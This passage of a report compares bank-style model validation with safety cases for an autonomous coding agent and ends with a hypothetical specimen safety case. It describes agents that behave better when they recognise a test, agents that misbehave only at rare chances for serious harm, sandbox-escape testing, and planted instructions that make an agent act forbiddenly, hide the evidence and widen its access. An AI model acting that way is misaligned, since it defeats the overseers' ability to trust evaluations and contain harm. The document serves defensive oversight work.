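| Independent validation | Potentially all five | Only with access and standing | Weeks of expert time per review |

A company that can't afford all of these practices should start with the list and the limits on use, which are cheap and don't depend on predicting the agent's behaviour. It should then compare the sandbox with the live system, and add a second sandbox last.

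### Where the comparison with banks fails

#### Severe harms are too rare to count

A bank gets about 250 trading results a year. If the coding agent destroys customer data once in 100,000 tasks and does 1,000 tasks a month, the company will wait about eight years on average for one such incident. The company can learn faster from near misses, which are dangerous actions that a barrier stopped or that staff reversed in time.

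Suppose the agent attempts a forbidden action in two of every 1,000 live tasks, and access controls block every attempt. To test the controls, engineers send 299 varied forbidden requests from the agent's account, targeting disposable test records, and the controls block them all. If the requests are independent, the engineers can be 95% confident that the controls fail less than 1% of the time. The estimated rate of harm is then at most about 0.2% × 1%, or two in 100,000 tasks. The engineers would need to observe about 150,000 live tasks without harm to show the same thing without the test.

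The multiplication assumes that the controls stop the agent's own attempts as reliably as they stop the engineers' requests. Nagaraj and Lee explain that the controls might not, because an attacker who plants instructions in a file the agent reads may make the agent misbehave, hide the evidence and gain wider access all at once. In their simulation, which uses invented numbers, the expected harm was 2.1 times the product of the separate averages.

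Near misses also reveal only the dangers that a barrier covers. Nothing stops the agent from deleting the invoicing table, so that mistake never produces a near miss. If the system hid the table for 100 days instead, the mistake would produce one, because the job that needs the table would fail while staff could still repair the damage.

#### Capital can't undo a catastrophe

Capital can absorb any trading loss up to its own size because both are money. Nagaraj and Lee point out that harms from agents have no common unit, that one protection can't replace another (extra reviewers don't make up for a missing backup), and that some harms are irreversible. In their mathematical model, if an irreversible harm is large and likely enough to exceed the limit, no amount of detection or repair can make up for a lack of prevention. This result assumes that reviewers can't stop the irreversible action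 in time, and Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that it weakens if reviewers sometimes can.

Narrower permissions for an agent are the closest counterpart to a bank's capital. Both impose a burden every day, even when nothing goes wrong. The company could also tighten permissions as evidence worsens, as the Basel rules raise a bank's capital multiplier after exceptions. For example, after five near misses in 1,000 tasks, a person might have to approve every database change, and after eight, the agent might lose permission to deploy anything.

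A sliding scale like this is safe only for harms the company can survive once. For irreversible harms, the company should withhold the permission from the start and have a person carry out the action through a separate system. Touzet and colleagues found a similar division in all five industries they compared, including nuclear power and finance. These industries combine firm guarantees against unacceptable events with probability estimates for other risks. The company can still cover some of an agent's mistakes with money, for example by keeping a reserve to refund customers billed twice.

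#### A portfolio doesn't know it is in a test

Traders respond to the models that measure their risk. JPMorgan's traders, for example, increased their position after a new model halved its measured risk. Nagaraj and Lee's claim that evaluation awareness has "no banking analogue" is therefore true of bonds, which don't respond to being measured, but not of traders.

A developer can check whether the coding agent recognises tests by comparing its harmless habits in the sandbox and on the live system. If it asks for confirmation before 96 per cent of risky changes in the sandbox but only 70 per cent of similar ones on the live system, either it can tell the two apart or the tasks differ in some way the engineers missed. Both possibilities weaken the sandbox evidence. An agent that behaves normally except when it sees a rare opportunity for serious harm would pass this check. Limiting what such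 an agent can do gives much better protection than any behavioural test.

#### AI systems don't last long enough

A bank can judge a model on a year of results, but a developer may replace an AI system after three months. A value-at-risk model replaced that often would have about 63 trading days of results. Over that period, an accurate model would average 0.6 exceptions and a model with double the stated exception rate would average 1.3, which is too small a difference to tell the two apart.

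Some of the evidence still holds when a developer replaces the agent. The live payment service fails just as often whichever agent calls it, and the access logs still record who reads each table. The developer has to repeat the tests that depend on the agent, such as whether it can escape the sandbox or recognise that it is in one. Nagaraj and Lee would have the agent validated again at every version change. A new version could also start with narrower permissions than the old one had.

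Developers can reuse a forecasting method across releases, so it can have a longer track record than any one agent. If a developer's sandbox has underestimated the rate of blocked actions by a factor of two to four in each of the last six releases, the developer has good reason to expect a similar error in the seventh. A large jump in capability would make this record less relevant.

### Can bank-style validation work for generative AI?

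Bankers were already divided over whether to validate generative and agentic AI systems when US regulators left these out of their April 2026 guidance. According to *Do banks still need to validate GenAI models?* (2026), an opinion piece on Risk.net, most of them classified Microsoft's AI assistant Copilot as a productivity tool, which let them skip the validation that a model would need. At least two, Bank of America and Goldman Sachs, validated such systems by default. The head of AI at another large bank told the site, "You cannot validate a foundation model." (A foundation model is a general-purpose AI system that others build products on.)

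The sceptics have a reasonable case. Traditional validators examine a model's theory and compare its predictions with results, but nobody fully understands how a foundation model works, and it may answer the same question differently each time. Stopping to validate every tool could also leave a bank behind its competitors.

Krishan Sharma, who manages model risk at Citigroup, concedes that foundation models are hard to validate in the traditional sense. He still wants banks to classify generative AI systems as models and validate them before use to expose their weaknesses. He would add other controls, most importantly a person who checks the output. Sharma says he tested his recommendation, but he hasn't published the results for confidentiality reasons.

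Bhattacharyya and colleagues at Wells Fargo showed in 2025 how a bank might add tests for invented facts and offensive language to its usual review of a model's design, results and monitoring. Their validators also check that a system works the same way in production as in development, which is close to checking an environment model. But their examples are mostly systems that summarise or draft text, so they offer little guidance on agents that act.

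A more serious difficulty with agents is that their behaviour can change between reviews. *SR 11-7 in the Age of Agentic AI* (Sharma, 2026), written before regulators replaced the old guidance, recommends adding continuous monitoring to periodic validation. Aldridge and Krawciw (2026) go further in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, arguing that rules built around a stable model don't work for agents that keep retraining. They propose alarms for behaviour changes, automatic shutdowns, and a way to confirm which version of a vendor's system is running. They tested the alarms only on synthetic data.

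They also provide some evidence that governance lags behind use. Of 75 large US money managers that disclosed using AI, only 24 reported a formal policy for governing it. (Their more striking figure, that 88 per cent of finance professionals have no working framework for agents, comes from a self-selected LinkedIn poll.)

Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, reports that the umbrella group for state regulators, whose members supervise about 79 per cent of US banks, published questions and risk tiers for examiners in September. In its November framework, the OCC suggests more independent validation where an agent's failure would do more damage, but tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk.

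A safety case covers one use in one setting, so it doesn't require validating a foundation model for every possible use, which sceptics rightly say nobody can do. If the model's answers vary randomly, a tester can run the same task many times and measure how often it goes wrong. The sceptics' objection hardly applies to the coding agent's sandbox, which is mostly ordinary software that engineers can compare with the live system piece by piece. They should therefore check the test environment even if the agent itself is hard to validate.

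Nobody seems to have published a comparison of failures at banks that validated these tools and banks that didn't, so the case for validation rests mainly on errors that reviewers have found elsewhere.

### A specimen for the coding agent

**This illustration uses a hypothetical company and invented figures.** It shows what the environment section of the coding agent's safety case might contain. The claim is that the agent, working without approval of each change, will not destroy or expose customer data or bill a customer twice. It covers one version of the agent for three months. If any entry fails, people go back to approving every change until the owner and the checker both agree the problem is fixed.

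**1. Payments**

- **Assumption:** The dummy payment service responds as the live one does.
- **Evidence:** Engineers replayed 5,000 recorded live requests through the dummy service and compared the responses.
- **Known mismatch:** About once in 1,000 requests, the live service takes the money and then reports a failure. The dummy service never does.
- **Limit on use:** Every charge carries a unique number, and the live service refuses a second charge with the same number.
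- **Owner:** Head of payments engineering.
- **Independent checker:** The finance team, which compares charges with invoices every day.
- **Withdraw the claim if:** The agent bills any customer twice, or false failures exceed three in 1,000 requests over a week.

**2. Users of each table**

- **Assumption:** The sandbox includes every job that reads the company's database.
- **Evidence:** Engineers searched 13 months of live access logs. They found one missing job, which produces the monthly invoices, and added it.
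- **Known mismatch:** The logs don't show jobs that run less than once a year, or what people do with data they have exported.
- **Margin:** The agent can hide a table but not erase it. The table stays recoverable for 100 days, and then a person decides.
- **Owner:** Database manager.
- **Independent checker:** Internal audit, which picks 20 tables at random and traces who uses them.
- **Withdraw the claim if:** Hiding a table breaks any job that isn't in the sandbox.

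**3. The sandbox's boundary**

- **Assumption:** Nothing the agent does in the sandbox can affect a live system.
- **Evidence:** Before each run, a program tries to reach live systems with every password in the copied files. The same version of the agent also spent 200 supervised runs looking for a way out of the sandbox, inside a second one.
- **Known mismatch:** The sandbox downloads software through a server that is connected to the internet.
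- **Limit on use:** The server supplies only approved packages, and the agent's instructions forbid it to use any password it finds.
- **Owner:** Head of infrastructure.
- **Independent checker:** A security firm that did not help to build the sandbox.
- **Withdraw the claim if:** Any run reaches an outside system, or the company changes the agent without repeating the escape test.

**4. Behaviour under test**

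- **Assumption:** The agent is as careful on the live system as in the sandbox.
- **Evidence:** On 300 matched pairs of tasks, it asked for confirmation before 96 per cent of risky changes in the sandbox and 91 per cent on the live system.
- **Known mismatch:** When asked, a copy of the agent identifies 70 per cent of the sandbox tasks as tests.
- **Limit on use:** The safety case gives no credit for good behaviour in the sandbox where an action would be irreversible. The agent has no permission to take such actions.
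- **Owner:** Head of AI evaluation.
- **Independent checker:** An outside evaluator, who chooses the matched tasks and keeps them secret until the test.
- **Withdraw the claim if:** The gap exceeds ten percentage points in any month, or the agent justifies a risky live action by saying that it is in a test.

**5. Backups**

- **Assumption:** Staff can restore any data that the agent damages.
- **Evidence:** In the last drill, they restored 50 randomly chosen tables within four hours.
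- **Known mismatch:** Backups run nightly, so a restored table can lack up to a day of changes.
- **Margin:** The database keeps a separate record of each day's changes for a week. The agent can't alter that record, the backups or the storage that holds them.
- **Owner:** Operations manager.
- **Independent checker:** Internal audit, which chooses the tables for each drill and watches the restoration.
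- **Withdraw the claim if:** A restoration fails, or the company changes its cloud provider or backup settings.

**6. The list of customer data**

- **Assumption:** The company knows which tables contain customer data.
- **Evidence:** A program searched every table for names, addresses and card numbers, and staff read samples from 200 tables.
- **Known mismatch:** The staff found customer details in three tables that the program had missed, all in free-text notes.
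- **Limit on use:** The access rules treat every table as customer data until a person has cleared it.
- **Owner:** Head of privacy.
- **Independent checker:** An outside privacy auditor, who reads a fresh sample every quarter.
- **Withdraw the claim if:** Anyone finds customer data in a cleared table.

Entries 2, 4, 5 and 6 rely on the system that controls the agent's permissions, so one mistake in that system could defeat all four protections at once. The company should test it separately, with planted requests like the 299 described earlier, and repeat the test whenever the access rules change.
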